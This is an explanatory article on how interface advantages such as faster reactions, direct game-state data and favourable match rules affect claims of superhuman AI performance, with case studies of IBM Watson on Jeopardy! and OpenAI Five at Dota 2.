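# Interface advantages in claims of superhuman AI performance

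## What an interface advantage is and why it matters to forecasters

An interface advantage is a benefit that a competitor gets from how it receives information or acts, rather than from making better decisions. These advantages matter most when artificial intelligence (AI) systems compete with people, because software can connect to a game or test in ways that no person can. For example, two players of a real-time strategy game, a war game in which both sides give orders continuously instead of taking turns, might have equal judgement. They would give the same orders if they saw the same position and had the same time to think. But if one sees only a small part of the map on screen and takes about a quarter of a second to respond to a surprise, while the other sees the whole map at once and responds in a tenth of that time, the second player will win most of their games. The win-loss record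 will look the same as if the second player had better judgement.

Since 2011, AI systems have beaten strong human competitors at a television quiz, video games and other contests. Forecasters of AI progress use such victories as data points, called milestones, which are dated achievements such as the first win over a champion. If an interface advantage accounted for part of the winning margin, a forecaster may apply a discount, which means letting the milestone change an estimate of general AI capability by less. Judging the discount takes some knowledge of what people can physically do.

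### How fast people react and aim

Reaction latency is the time between an event and a competitor's first response to it, measured in milliseconds (ms, thousandths of a second). Tests of simple reaction time, in which a person waits for one expected signal and presses one button, give the lower limit for humans. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods et al., 2015) reports a mean of 231 ms among 1,469 adults in New Zealand, or 213 ms after subtracting monitor and mouse delays. Participants aged 18 to 24 averaged 200 ms after the same correction. Detecting the signal took about 131 ms of the total, and moving the finger took most of the rest.

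Games usually require a person to tell signals apart and pick the matching response, and choice reaction time measures how long this takes. In *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (2015), the same team had nearly the same group press one mouse button for a blue letter P and the other for letters of a different shape or colour. The mean reaction time rose to 550 ms, and the youngest age group averaged 472 ms. The team lists other large studies, with different tasks and ages, whose results range from 475 to 801 ms. In a browser test with 66 people, *Game Player Response Times versus Task Dexterity and Decision Complexity* (Jiang, Kundu and Claypool, 2020) found that responding took about 50% longer with two possible responses than with one, and about twice as long with three.

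A mouse adds the cost of aiming. Fitts' law, which Paul Fitts described in 1954, relates the time T that a person needs to select a target to the target's distance D and width W:

T = k₁ + k₂ × log₂(2D / W)

The logarithm is the index of difficulty, in bits, and the two constants depend on the people and the task. For the 88 people in their aiming test, Jiang and colleagues fitted k₁ = 0.49 seconds and k₂ = 0.08 seconds per bit. A target 800 pixels away and 50 pixels wide has a difficulty of log₂(32) = 5 bits, so the line predicts 0.49 + 5 × 0.08 = 0.89 seconds from the target's appearance to the click. Halving the width adds 0.08 seconds. The line accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the data, so it predicts single clicks poorly. A program that sends a target's coordinates straight to the game has none of this delay, and it takes no longer to click a small distant target than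 a large near one.

Practice speeds people up only a little. Szabo, Stoian and colleagues (2026), in *Psychomotor Performance in Esports Players*, compared 35 people who played the team battle game League of Legends for at least 20 hours a week with 36 people who played little or not at all. The regular players had a simple reaction time of 184 ms with the right hand, against 229 ms for the other group. They took 556 ms against 663 ms on a choice task, and 389 ms against 506 ms to hit each target in an aiming test. These were browser tests, so the figures include some hardware delay, and quick people may simply be more likely to take up the game. *Biomarkers of professional cybersportsmen* reports that professional players of the shooting game Counter-Strike beat novices by 25 to 64 ms on three reaction tests. Gains of that size cannot close a tenfold gap, since a competitor that responds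 in 25 ms would still be about 160 ms faster than the regular League of Legends players.

### What the two sides receive and what the rules allow

Speed also includes the action rate, the number of commands a competitor issues per unit of time, which games usually measure in actions per minute (APM). *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) gives a norm of about 300 APM, or five commands a second, for professional players of fast strategy games. An AI acting at the same rate as a person may still accomplish more, because people waste some clicks and misplace others.

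The largest difference in information is often that the AI receives structured game state, meaning exact data about objects and positions, from the game software instead of a picture on a screen. Some recent tests withhold this data. *LOLPlay* (2026), a benchmark built on League of Legends, gives AI agents screenshots and a mouse and keyboard, with no list of units or their health. This interface puts the agents at a disadvantage, because the game keeps running while they work out a reply and an enemy may have moved before the click arrives.

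The match format is the set of rules for a comparison, such as time limits, number of attempts, permitted tools, number of games and excluded parts of the task. The human baseline is the human performance that an AI result is compared with, together with the people and conditions that produced it. A comparison has matched conditions when the AI's inputs, speed and rules are close to those of its human opponents. To match conditions, *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (2026) gave human players the same guide, browser, screen size and five-minute limit per level as its AI agents. It ran each agent 20 times on every level but recruited only three people, which is a weak baseline however closely the conditions match.

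Researchers find out how much one feature contributes by running an ablation, an experiment that removes or weakens that feature and measures what changes. *GameWorld* (2026) includes a case study that comes close to an ablation. The same AI model played the same Mario-style game twice, once through raw key presses and mouse movements and once through higher-level commands that describe what to do. Only the controls differed, so the researchers could attribute the difference in play to them. One pair of runs illustrates the method but doesn't measure the size of the effect.

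### Three meanings of "superhuman"

People who call an AI system superhuman may mean that it wins under the rules used, that it makes better decisions than people do, or that AI in general has advanced. A scoreboard is the evidence for a win. Showing better decision quality, which is how good a competitor's choices are when speed, precision and information are equal, requires a comparison under matched conditions or an ablation. Showing a general advance requires evidence from many different tasks.

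Writers on AI evaluation have complained for years that people conflate these claims. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined tests of language understanding and found flaws that favoured the systems or made the comparison with people unfair. It concluded that the evidence available then neither supported claims of superhuman performance nor showed that people were better. AI has advanced a great deal since, but researchers still mostly report a benchmark score as if it were the capability itself, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

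Forecasters want to know how well an AI makes decisions and how much general progress there has been, because both bear on tasks that nobody has tried yet. Fast reactions help only in tasks that reward them. But forecasters usually observe only a win. *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (2020) describes the typical milestone as an event in which an AI plays people of increasing skill and the game's own rules decide the winner. Suppose an AI wins 90 games out of 100. It could have done so with better judgement and no interface advantage, with equal judgement and an interface advantage that added 40 wins to the 50 it would get under matched conditions, or even with worse judgement and a very large interface advantage.

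One remedy is to write the conditions into the forecast. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers when AI would beat the best players of the strategy game StarCraft II "given a video of the screen", which rules out structured game state. Another is to change the conditions and see whether the result changes. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone uses a distinction from linguistics between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when prompted. One of his examples is Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whom researchers taught sign language because a chimpanzee's vocal tract may be unable to form English sounds. Nim learned some signs but never mastered the grammar, which was better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than a failure to speak would have been.

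Firestone mostly discusses cases where machines fail, but the same reasoning applies when they win. If a system still wins after researchers remove its fast reactions, better decisions become the more likely explanation. He recommends placing human-like limits on machines or machine-like limits on people.

Correcting for an interface advantage provides no evidence that good decisions in one game amount to general progress. For example, a Go program with excellent judgement may be unable to play on a board of another size. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on tracking artificial general intelligence, proposes testing a system on ten broad cognitive abilities and comparing it with a representative sample of adults who have the same instructions, response format and access to tools.

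### Seven dimensions of fairness

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account of how a person and a program can differ when playing a game. It lists seven dimensions and treats each as a matter of degree.

| Dimension | Example of a difference | Interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A person clicks on each unit to read its health; a program receives every value in a list | Yes |
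| Output | A person moves a mouse imprecisely; a program names an ability and its target in one command | Yes |
| Experience | By the estimate in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the Go program AlphaGo probably played a hundred million practice games and the champion Lee Sedol 50,000 | No |
| Knowledge | The chess computer Deep Blue used a database of openings during play; tournament rules forbid that to people | No, but part of the match format |
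| Compute | A program simulates future positions during the game; a person may not use spare boards to do so | No, but part of the match format |
| Psychological | A champion tires or becomes afraid; a program does not | No |
| Common-sense | A person guesses that a cracked wall will break if bombed; a program may have to learn it | No |

The third column follows from the definition at the start, since only input and output concern the connection between competitor and game. Reaction speed is part of output. Contests between people make a similar distinction. Canaan and colleagues observe that sports openly address physical differences, through weight divisions and bans on certain drugs, while a player who knows more or stays calmer is just considered better. People may find these same strengths unfair in a machine.

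Input and output matter far less in board games. A human assistant entered Lee Sedol's moves into AlphaGo and placed its replies on the board. Using a camera and a robot arm instead would have taken more engineering but would hardly have improved AlphaGo's play.

In video games, making the program play from the screen image narrows the gap but doesn't close it. A program that reads pixels can still judge far more accurately than a person whether an enemy is within range, while a person can recognise a coin, a spider and a fire at a glance and know which to collect, which to attack and which to avoid. Canaan and colleagues also oppose requiring screen input before taking a result seriously, since game research would then have to wait until computer vision was essentially solved.

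They conclude that no completely fair comparison exists. Giving the human more and more aids, such as notes, spare boards and look-up tables, eventually leads to a match where the same algorithm picks the moves for both sides. If we instead forbid the machine every technique that seems unfair, no machine victory would count, because every program ultimately follows instructions. Making the match equal on all seven dimensions would require a system equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human with a human history. For this reason, and because games and programs vary so much, they infer that success in any single game cannot establish human-level intelligence.

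A forecaster can accept all of this and still learn from imperfect comparisons by asking a narrower question about how much the result changes when one dimension moves closer to human conditions. The paper denies that game victories are meaningless. It notes that a major victory usually prompts further research, which makes the system less dependent on extremely fast reactions, human expertise or huge amounts of practice. Those later versions may be more informative to a forecaster than the event that made the news.

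Canaan and colleagues also note that a high action rate and access to vast amounts of information, though unfair in a game, could be "extremely desirable" in real-world problems. Whether to discount these advantages therefore depends on the forecast. Someone predicting when software will take over a task where quick responses matter should count the speed in full. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which must spot hazards quickly as well as correctly. They would measure speed for all abilities but treat it as a separate quantity, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They also prefer to test a whole system with its built-in tools, though they concede that it is awkward for a model's measured intelligence to depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

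### Studying strategies instead of win records

In *Considerations for Comparing Video Game AI Agents with Humans* (2020), the psychologist Christopher Madan argues that a win teaches little if it depends on faster reactions and steadier aim, because nobody would be surprised that software has these advantages over people. He proposes looking instead at the strategies an agent uses during the test, especially ones that people had not found. He sets aside how long the agent trained, because evolution has prepared the human brain in ways that make practice hours hard to compare. He limits his criticism to real-time games and exempts chess and Go.

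Madan proposes a person with tools as a fairer baseline. Hobbyists who make tool-assisted speed-runs slow a game down and time each button press to a single frame. In the Atari game Seaquest, the record Madan cites for ordinary play was 276,510 points, while tool-assisted players have reached the maximum of 999,999. Much of the gap between a good human score and a perfect one can thus come from execution. But the method may overcorrect, because slowing the game also gives the person more time to think.

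Strategies are hard to interpret because the best one depends on what a competitor can carry out. Madan illustrates this with human Rubik's Cube solvers. Twenty moves are enough to solve the puzzle from any position, but most competitive solvers use a method that averages 55 because it balances the number of moves against the number of sequences they must memorise. Similarly, an agent with perfect control of its units may adopt a plan that would be foolish for a player without it.

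One way to check whether an AI's advantage comes from its interface is to see whether people can copy its strategy. One AI agent found a bug in the arcade game Q*bert that gave it close to a million points. A person later reproduced the trick on a game console, so it did not depend on inhumanly fast button presses. Backgammon is a cleaner case because players take turns and speed gives no advantage. In the early 1990s the program TD-Gammon lost a 40-game series to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Judged by that series alone, it was not yet superhuman. But it preferred to play certain opening rolls differently from experts, and later computer analysis confirmed its choice. Canaan and colleagues report that this choice is now standard among human players.

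## IBM Watson on Jeopardy!: the buzzer (2011)

On the American television quiz Jeopardy!, speed on the buzzer decides who gets to answer. In January 2011 Watson, a question-answering computer that IBM had built over about four years, played a two-game match against the show's two most successful contestants. Ken Jennings had won 74 games in a row, and Brad Rutter held the record for prize money. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014), the IBM team's account of how Watson bet and chose clues, gives the final scores as $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

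### How contestants ring in

A game has two rounds of 30 clues and one last clue called Final Jeopardy. The host reads each clue aloud, and the first player to press a handheld button may answer. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the player's score, and a wrong one subtracts it and lets the others try. Only the player who picks a Daily Double, of which there are three per game, may answer it, and in Final Jeopardy all three players write down an answer. On the other 57 of the 61 clues, a player has to win a race to the button before answering.

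*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explains that players cannot ring in until the host has finished reading the clue and a light comes on around the board. A player who presses too early is locked out for half a second, which is usually long enough for somebody else to take the clue. Contestants can wait for the light and react to it, which takes a person about 200 ms even on a simple reaction test. Or they can listen to the host's voice and try to press just as the light comes on, at the risk of a lockout.

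Watson could neither see nor hear. Gondek (2010), in *How Watson “sees,” “hears,” and “speaks” to play Jeopardy!*, described its connection to the game a few weeks before the match:

1. When the clue appeared on the board, the show's system sent Watson the same words as a text message. Jennings and Rutter read them on the board at that moment.
2. While the host read aloud, Watson searched its stored documents and calculated a confidence score, an estimated probability that its best answer was right. Ferrucci and colleagues put the time available at one to six seconds, with an average of about three. The humans used the same seconds to think.
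3. When the operator switched on the light, Watson received an electronic signal. Jennings and Rutter had to see the light or predict it.
4. If the confidence score was high enough, Watson triggered a mechanical thumb, which pressed the same type of button that the humans held.

Watson had a thumb because the show wanted the computer to press a physical button, as people must, to make the game as fair as possible, an IBM spokeswoman told the Associated Press (2011). Pressing the button added a small delay, though Gondek called the device a "very fast solenoid" in a talk at MIT, according to The Tech's *For Watson, Jeopardy! is elementary* (2011). The larger difference between Watson and the human players was in step 3, because Watson did not have to notice anything.

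Text input probably mattered less for speed, since the humans could read ahead of the host too. But it meant that Watson did not have to recognise speech or print. Gondek told the journalist Timothy Prickett Morgan that IBM considered the language problem hard enough without adding speech recognition (Morgan 2011, *Humans Fight, But Watson’s Chips Beat Quiz Champs*). Text input also hurt Watson, which could not hear its opponents and once repeated a wrong answer that Jennings had just given.

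### Which clues Watson faced

IBM and the show's producers agreed to leave out two kinds of clue. Audiovisual clues use a picture, sound or video, such as a photograph of a B-52 bomber that contestants must name. Special-instruction clues need a spoken explanation from the host. Ferrucci and colleagues cite a category where players had to split a word into two postal abbreviations, so that "Vain" stood for Virginia and Indiana. Puzzle categories that need no explanation, such as rhymes, stayed in. They make up only 2 to 3% of clues, but they come five at a time and can lose a player the game.

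Gondek compared the missing audiovisual clues to the allowance the show makes for blind and deaf contestants. That accommodation is reasonable for a person, but it removes part of the task when the aim is to judge how much of human quiz-playing a computer has matched, so the match format favoured Watson in this respect.

The producers also had a third party draw the match clues at random from shows already written but not yet aired, because IBM feared that writers who knew about Watson would aim at its weaknesses.

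### Who got the clues

The Los Angeles Times' *'Jeopardy!' challenge, Day 2* (2011) reported that Watson beat the others to the buzzer on 24 of the 30 clues in the second round of the first game. That count is slightly too high, because Morgan's clue-by-clue scores show that two of the 24 were Daily Doubles, on which nobody had to race. Watson was therefore first on at most 22 of 28.

Morgan's scores can also be used to count correct answers over the whole match. This count only approximates buzzer wins because it omits clues that the first player to ring in got wrong.

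| Round | Watson's correct answers on buzzer clues | Jennings's and Rutter's combined |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1, first round | 14 | 14 |
| Game 1, second round | 21 | 5 |
| Game 2, first round | about 9 | about 18 |
| Game 2, second round | 17 | 11 |

Watson gave a little over half of all the correct answers, but the rounds varied a lot. CIO Insight's *'New Computer Overlord' Watson Beats Jeopardy Champs* (2011) describes Watson's two opponents, Jennings and Rutter, repeatedly beating it to the buzzer in the second game, and Jennings led after that game's first round.

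Watson's betting widened its final margin, but it also had a large lead on the buzzer clues. Without the Daily Doubles and Final Jeopardy, Watson would have had $53,200, Jennings $17,000 and Rutter $11,000. The buzzer's effect is easier to see in a practice round the day before the match. Nobody answered wrongly, so the scores depended only on who rang in on which clues. The science writer Juli Berwald reports that Watson scored $4,400, Jennings $3,400 and Rutter $1,200.

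### IBM's defence and Jennings's complaint

Gondek argued before the match that Watson's buzzing was "not instantaneous". On some clues it would not finish its calculation in time, and on all of them it had to wait for the signal and then move its mechanical thumb. The best human players anticipate the end of the host's sentence, and Gondek wrote that they can and do ring in faster than Watson's best possible reaction. Watson also rang in only when its confidence score was high enough.

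Shortly after the broadcast, Jennings wrote in Slate that games between people are "more often won by the fastest thumb than the fastest brain", and that Watson's solenoid, which fired with perfect timing, magnified this advantage. He expected to need lucky breaks because Watson "couldn't be beaten on speed". He also partly blamed himself, admitting that he had started too aggressively and missed expensive clues, and that he had guessed wrong about where the last Daily Double was.

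IBM's own figures fall between the two accounts. To simulate games, Tesauro and colleagues estimated Watson's chance of winning the buzzer when both humans were also trying for it. The estimates were about 80% against average contestants, 73% against champions and 70% against players as strong as Jennings and Rutter. Three equally quick players would each have a 33% chance.

Gondek was right that people could beat Watson to the button, and stronger players did so more often. But two of the best players ever, timing their presses by ear, together won only about 30% of these races. The blog post *Humanity Lost on Jeopardy!* (dreeves, 2011) raises the possibility that they got in first only when Watson had not finished working out its answer, so even 30% may overstate how well they could compete on speed. The confidence rule does not offset Watson's advantage, because it limits how many clues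 Watson tries for but does not slow its presses.

### A worked example

Suppose three players face 100 clues, and each tries to ring in on 85 of them, close to the 85.5% that Tesauro and colleagues estimate for the ten best human players. For simplicity, suppose also that the clues each player knows are independent of what the others know, and that everyone who rings in answers correctly. All three will then try to ring in on the same clue about 61 times. If they are equally skilled with the buzzer, each will get about 33 clues.

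If one player wins 70% of the three-way races and the relative speeds stay the same, that player wins about 82% of races against a single rival. The fast player gets 63 clues, including 43 from three-way races, 18 from two-way races and 2 that nobody else tried to answer. The two rivals know just as much but get about 18 each.

| Clues the fast player tries for | Buzzer | Fast player gets | Each rival gets |
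|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | All equal | 33 | 33 |
| 85 | Wins 70% of three-way races | 63 | 18 |
| 85 | Always first | 85 | 7 |
| 70 | All equal | 27 | 36 |
| 70 | Wins 70% of three-way races | 52 | 24 |

In the last two rows, the fast player knows less than the others. It would come last in a fair buzzer race, but the 70% advantage gives it more than twice as many clues as either rival. Watson's actual share of the correct answers, about 56%, lies between the table's 52% and 63%. The result of the two-game match therefore fits both a Watson that knew as much as Jennings and Rutter and one that knew noticeably less.

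The example depends on how often players try to answer the same clue. The New Yorker (2011) claimed that all three contestants think they know the answer nine times out of ten, which would make the buzzer matter even more. The IBM estimates imply a rate closer to two times in three for the very best players, and much lower for ordinary contestants, who try to answer only 61% of clues.

A small rule change could have removed most of Watson's buzzer advantage. dreeves proposed treating everyone who rings in within the first fraction of a second as tied and choosing among them at random. The table's "all equal" rows would then apply, and the scores would have been a much better measure of who knew the answers.

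### IBM's evidence on accuracy

David Ferrucci, who led the project, later wrote of the match that a computer had been better than human experts at answering a broad range of questions (Ferrucci, 2013). The scores alone cannot support that claim because they also depend on the buzzer. IBM did have evidence that excluded the buzzer. It was based on percent answered, which is the share of clues a system chooses to answer, and precision, which is the share of those answers that are right.

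A system can trade precision against the percentage of clues it answers by changing the confidence score it requires before answering. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate this with a system that would get 40 of 100 clues right if it had to answer them all. If its confidence scores were perfect, it could answer only the 50 clues it was most confident about and get 40 right, for 80% precision. If the scores were useless, its precision would stay at 40% however few clues it chose. Plotting precision against percent answered gives a curve for each version of the system.

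The team plotted the winners of nearly 2,000 past games as points on the same graph and called the result the "Winners Cloud". Winners typically answered 40 to 50% of the clues with a precision of 85 to 95%. During his 2004 streak, Jennings averaged 62% of the clues at 92% precision. IBM's older question-answering system, after four weeks of adaptation to Jeopardy!, had a precision of 13% when it answered every clue and 47% on the 5% of clues it was most confident about. Slides from IBM Research (2010) show the curve rising with each version from 2007 until November 2010, when it is labelled "Now Playing in the Winners Cloud". The Computing Community Consortium, a US computing research body, also reported from a talk by Ferrucci that Watson was playing consistently in the cloud by late 2010.

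This is good evidence that Watson's answers were accurate, but it compares Watson and the human winners under different conditions. Watson's curve assumes that it could answer any clue it selected. The human points, as Ferrucci and colleagues acknowledge, count only clues on which the winner also buzzed in before two opponents. For example, a champion who answered 45% of the clues may have known the answers to 80% of them.

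Tesauro and colleagues made estimates, for a different purpose, that provide the missing correction. They fitted a simulation to past games to infer how often players tried to ring in, whether or not they succeeded. The 100 best players tried on 80% of clues, with a precision of 89%. The ten best tried on 85.5%, with a precision of 91.5%. Watson's design target was to answer about 70% of clues with a precision above 80%, which is below both groups. Reaching the cloud shows that Watson was about as precise on its most confident half of the clues as human winners were on the half they managed to get, but not that it could have answered 85% of the clues as reliably as Jennings.

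Too few clues were played without a buzzer race to show how much the buzzer helped Watson. Watson got four of its five Daily Doubles right and one of its two Final Jeopardy clues, missing the other by giving Toronto as a US city. Jennings and Rutter each got both Final Jeopardy clues right.

Watson's results against other opponents are more informative about its overall strength, though the buzzer affected these too. In 2010 it won 39 of 55 practice games, or 71%, against former contestants who had reached at least the semi-finals of the show's Tournament of Champions. Three equal players would each win about a third. Part of Watson's success came from better decisions about betting and choosing clues, which Tesauro and colleagues tested with something like an ablation. In simulated games, Watson won 50% of the time with simple rules of thumb and 70% with its full set of strategies, and buzzer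 speed did not contribute to that gain.

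## OpenAI Five at Dota 2: game data, reaction time and restricted rules (2017–2019)

Fast reactions can help at any moment in the video game Dota 2, whereas Watson's speed mattered only at the buzzer. Between 2017 and 2019, the AI company OpenAI built programs that beat professional Dota 2 players. During that time, it slowed the programs' reactions and lifted many of the special rules it had started with.

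Dota 2, which Valve released in 2013, is a game in which two teams of five compete on a square map. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own spells, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Heroes earn gold by killing enemies and creeps, the small soldiers that march out of each base, and spend it on items. Fog hides the map from players except near their own team's units and buildings. A game usually lasts about 45 minutes. Before it starts, the teams take turns picking heroes in a stage called the draft.

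### What the agents received and how they acted

OpenAI's programs read the game through Valve's programming interface for Dota bots instead of looking at a screen. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the final system received about 16,000 values at each step. These covered up to 189 units and gave each one's exact position, recent health, attack damage, speed and distance from the agent's hero. For heroes, they also included items and spells, with the time left until each was ready again.

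The interface hid everything in the fog, as a player's screen does, so in principle both sides had access to the same information. But the agents received all of it at every step, while a person sees one part of the map at a time and has to click on units or open menus for details. The researcher Alex Irpan (2018) thought the agents' view of the game was well beyond any human's. According to The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota* (2018), the agents could also calculate exactly whether an enemy was in range, which players judge by eye.

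Some inputs also gave the agent information that human players must work out for themselves. One marked whether a hero was using an ability, which a person must recognise from an animation. Others came from scripts that estimated facts the game doesn't display directly, such as whether a particular enemy was attacking the agent's hero.

Until shortly before June 2018, the data also left out the zones where one hero's spell rains shrapnel, although players can see them on the screen. When OpenAI (2018) introduced its five-hero system, OpenAI Five, it reported that the agents had learned to walk out of these zones once their health began to drop, but not to avoid entering them.

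An agent acted by choosing a command, such as "attack" or a particular spell, and a target, which was either a unit from the list or a point on a nine-by-nine grid. It did not use a mouse, so it could not click on the wrong unit by accident. Hand-written rules controlled item purchases, spell upgrades and the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop to the heroes.

The agents could act at most 7.5 times a second, or 450 actions per minute (APM). In June 2018 they averaged 150 to 170 APM, about half the norm for professionals in fast strategy games. Berner and colleagues consider reaction time a better measure of dexterity in Dota than APM, because a Dota player doesn't command a whole army.

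### From 67 to 217 milliseconds

OpenAI's first Dota bot, which played one against one in 2017, had an average reaction latency of 67 ms. OpenAI Five started at about 80 ms, a figure that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman explained to The Register. The game runs at 30 frames a second, or 33 ms a frame, and the agents looked at every fourth frame. They therefore saw an unexpected event zero to three frames after it happened, or 1.5 on average, and could respond one frame later. The average delay was 2.5 frames, or 82.5 ms.

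In July 2018 OpenAI raised the latency to 200 ms. Berner and colleagues report that the final system's latency averaged 217 ms and ranged from 167 to 267 ms. In that version the game ran for four more frames while the network computed its response. Adding these to the earlier 2.5 frames gives 6.5 frames, or 217 ms, so this change alone could explain the whole increase. They say its main purpose was to stop the game and the network from waiting for each other, which made training more efficient but slowed reactions somewhat.

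OpenAI compared the agents' 217 ms with a typical human reaction time of about 250 ms, which makes the agents look slightly faster. The real gap was probably much larger, because the 250 ms comes from a controlled experiment. In a game, a player has to recognise which of several spells is coming, choose a reply and aim it. Even in a simple choice test, people take about half a second. Berner and colleagues concede that 250 ms is likely too low for a Dota game. The agents' latency also stayed the same however crowded the fight was.

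The agents could choose which of the next four frames to act on, which would have allowed perfectly timed actions. They never learned to use this option, and acting at the first opportunity worked better.

Berner and colleagues ran ablations on several features of training, including the amount of data per update and the number of heroes, but none on reaction latency. The closest thing to a test is OpenAI's remark in July 2018 that it had not "seen evidence of changes in gameplay" after increasing the latency from 80 to 200 ms.

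### The matches and their rules

The table combines the match list in Berner and colleagues with OpenAI's announcements.

| Date | Opponents | Average latency | Main restrictions | Result for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Dendi, a former world champion, one against one | 67 ms | None beyond the one-against-one format | Won 2–0 |
| June 2018 | OpenAI staff and audience teams | 80 ms | Same five heroes on both sides, several couriers, no invisibility | Won 4–0 |
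| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 200 ms | 18 heroes, five invulnerable couriers, some items banned | Won 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret, in private | 200 ms | Several couriers | Lost 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars | 200 ms | Preset heroes, one courier that enemies could kill | Lost both games |
| October 2018 to February 2019 | Three professional teams, in private | About 200 ms | Limited hero pool | Won 10–0 |
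| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 217 ms | 17 heroes, no items that let a player control several units | Won 2–0 |
| 18–21 April 2019 | 3,193 public teams | 217 ms | As against OG | Won 7,215 of 7,257 |

The 2017 bot played under standard tournament rules, but one against one, which is a much smaller game than five against five. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that in the three days up to its win over Dendi, the bot beat Arteezy, a top professional, 10–0 and Sumail, a leading one-against-one player, 6–0. OpenAI later acknowledged that differences in reaction time and information matter most in this format because there is no teamwork to offset them.

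The five-against-five games started with far more restrictions. Both teams played the same five heroes. The rules banned wards, items that reveal part of the map, and also banned fighting Roshan, a powerful monster that teams take risks to kill for its reward. By the match on 5 August, OpenAI had lifted these restrictions and enlarged the hero pool to 18. The bots still won the first two games in under 25 minutes each, against players in the top 0.05%. Training had continued in the meantime, so the effect of each rule cannot be separated from the effect of more practice.

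In the third game, the audience drafted the bots' heroes and deliberately chose a weak lineup. The system estimated its chance of winning at about 2.9%, and it lost.

A small hero pool can also favour a machine in the draft. With 17 heroes, there are 4,900,896 ways to form two teams of five. OpenAI used the network to estimate the winning chances for each of these in advance, and a program then searched the estimates for the best pick at each turn. With all 117 heroes there would be about 22 quadrillion combinations, far too many to list. Against OG, the system's estimate of its chances rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after the humans' first pick. OG had no such table, and its players were used to a game with a hundred more heroes. The Wire quoted a similar complaint about the August match, that the two sides had trained for different games and were playing the one the bots knew.

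Private matches provide a check on this advantage. In January 2019 the bots beat the professional team SG Esports in two games where both sides had the same heroes, one drafted game and one game with a preset line-up. OpenAI also tested a larger hero pool in small-scale runs, where training with 80 heroes was about 20% slower than with 17. But those runs covered only early training, and the agents never played people with the larger pool.

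### Why the bots lost in August 2018

Seventeen days after its win on 5 August, OpenAI Five played at The International, Dota 2's annual world championship, and lost both games. Until 18 August, four days before the first game, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, which could bring healing items during a fight without risk. OpenAI then switched to the normal single courier, which enemies can kill. On the same day it removed some observations that OpenAI Five had used in its earlier wins. Berner and colleagues call these "cheating" observations, in their own quotation marks, but don't explain what they were.

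The bots' defeat can't be attributed with confidence to the loss of these advantages, because other conditions also changed. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) notes that the opponents were much stronger and that a third party had chosen the heroes. Engadget's *AI isn't good enough to beat the best 'Dota 2' players* (2018) also reported that the changing rules made the two events hard to compare.

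The bots still had several couriers when they played private games against Team Secret, a top professional team, on 9 August. Team Secret won two games to one, so strong opponents could evidently win before the rules changed. The bots won in 17 minutes and lost in 39 and 49 minutes. Berner and colleagues describe an early style of play that relied on large fights and could not recover from falling behind. Faster reactions help most in fights, so a system with this interface could look superb for 20 minutes and still lose to a team with a better long-term plan.

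The later wins are good evidence that the bots' decisions improved. Between August 2018 and April 2019, the bots went from two losses to 12 straight wins against professional teams, while their reaction latency stayed near 200 ms and the courier rule became stricter. A faster interface can't explain that change, though the bots did receive some additional data, such as timers for when certain resources would appear. The main difference was a larger network and much more training. In 2019, OpenAI also trained a second agent from scratch in the final environment. It won over 98% of its games against the version that had defeated OG, and because both had the same interface, the second agent must have used it better.

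This evidence is about improvement and does not measure how much of the margin over OG came from the interface. To measure that, OpenAI would have had to play the same agent against the same players with a longer delay or a restricted view of the map.

### "Basically cheating"

After the August match, the journalist Matthew Gault argued in Motherboard that the bots' win depended on restrictive rules and an inhuman advantage. His headline appears in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Beating Humans At 'Dota 2' Because It's Basically Cheating*. According to Canaan and colleagues, he pointed out that tournaments have disqualified people for using mice that perform several actions with one click, and he compared the bots to a whole team with "programmable mice and telepathy".

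The first comparison is fair, since one command from an agent did what takes a person several key presses and a careful mouse movement. The second is partly right. A separate copy of the same network controlled each hero, and in June 2018 OpenAI said there was no explicit communication channel between them. The final version did combine some of the five copies' processed inputs, but these were nearly identical. The more important advantage was that all five agents had learned the same habits and saw everything the team could see at the same moment, while human teammates have to look around and tell each other what they see.

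The AI researcher Mike Cook viewed the project favourably overall but, according to Canaan and colleagues, observed that even with a latency of 200 ms the bots interrupted spells and combined powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people. The interface explains this. To interrupt a spell, a person must be looking at the right part of the screen, recognise the animation, decide who should respond and hit a moving target with the mouse, and any of these steps can be delayed or go wrong. The agents received a direct signal that an enemy was casting, and they selected the target by name. A latency of 200 ms limits how soon a response can begin, but it adds no distraction, misreading or aiming error.

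The human players in the August match noticed the same thing. In PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, the player Fogged said human teams pause to work out whether they are stronger than the enemy, while the bots worked this out at once and attacked. His teammate MoonMeander described being about to kill a bot when a courier arrived with a healing item, which the bot used instantly. He was sure no person could have done that.

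But the interface explains only some hesitation. A player may pause because they can't see an enemy's exact health, but they may also pause as a matter of judgement, because they are less certain than the bot about who would win the fight. The bots received the health data directly but had to learn from practice what it implied about the fight. Berner and colleagues report that the final agent was unusually good at judging when to attack with a badly wounded hero.

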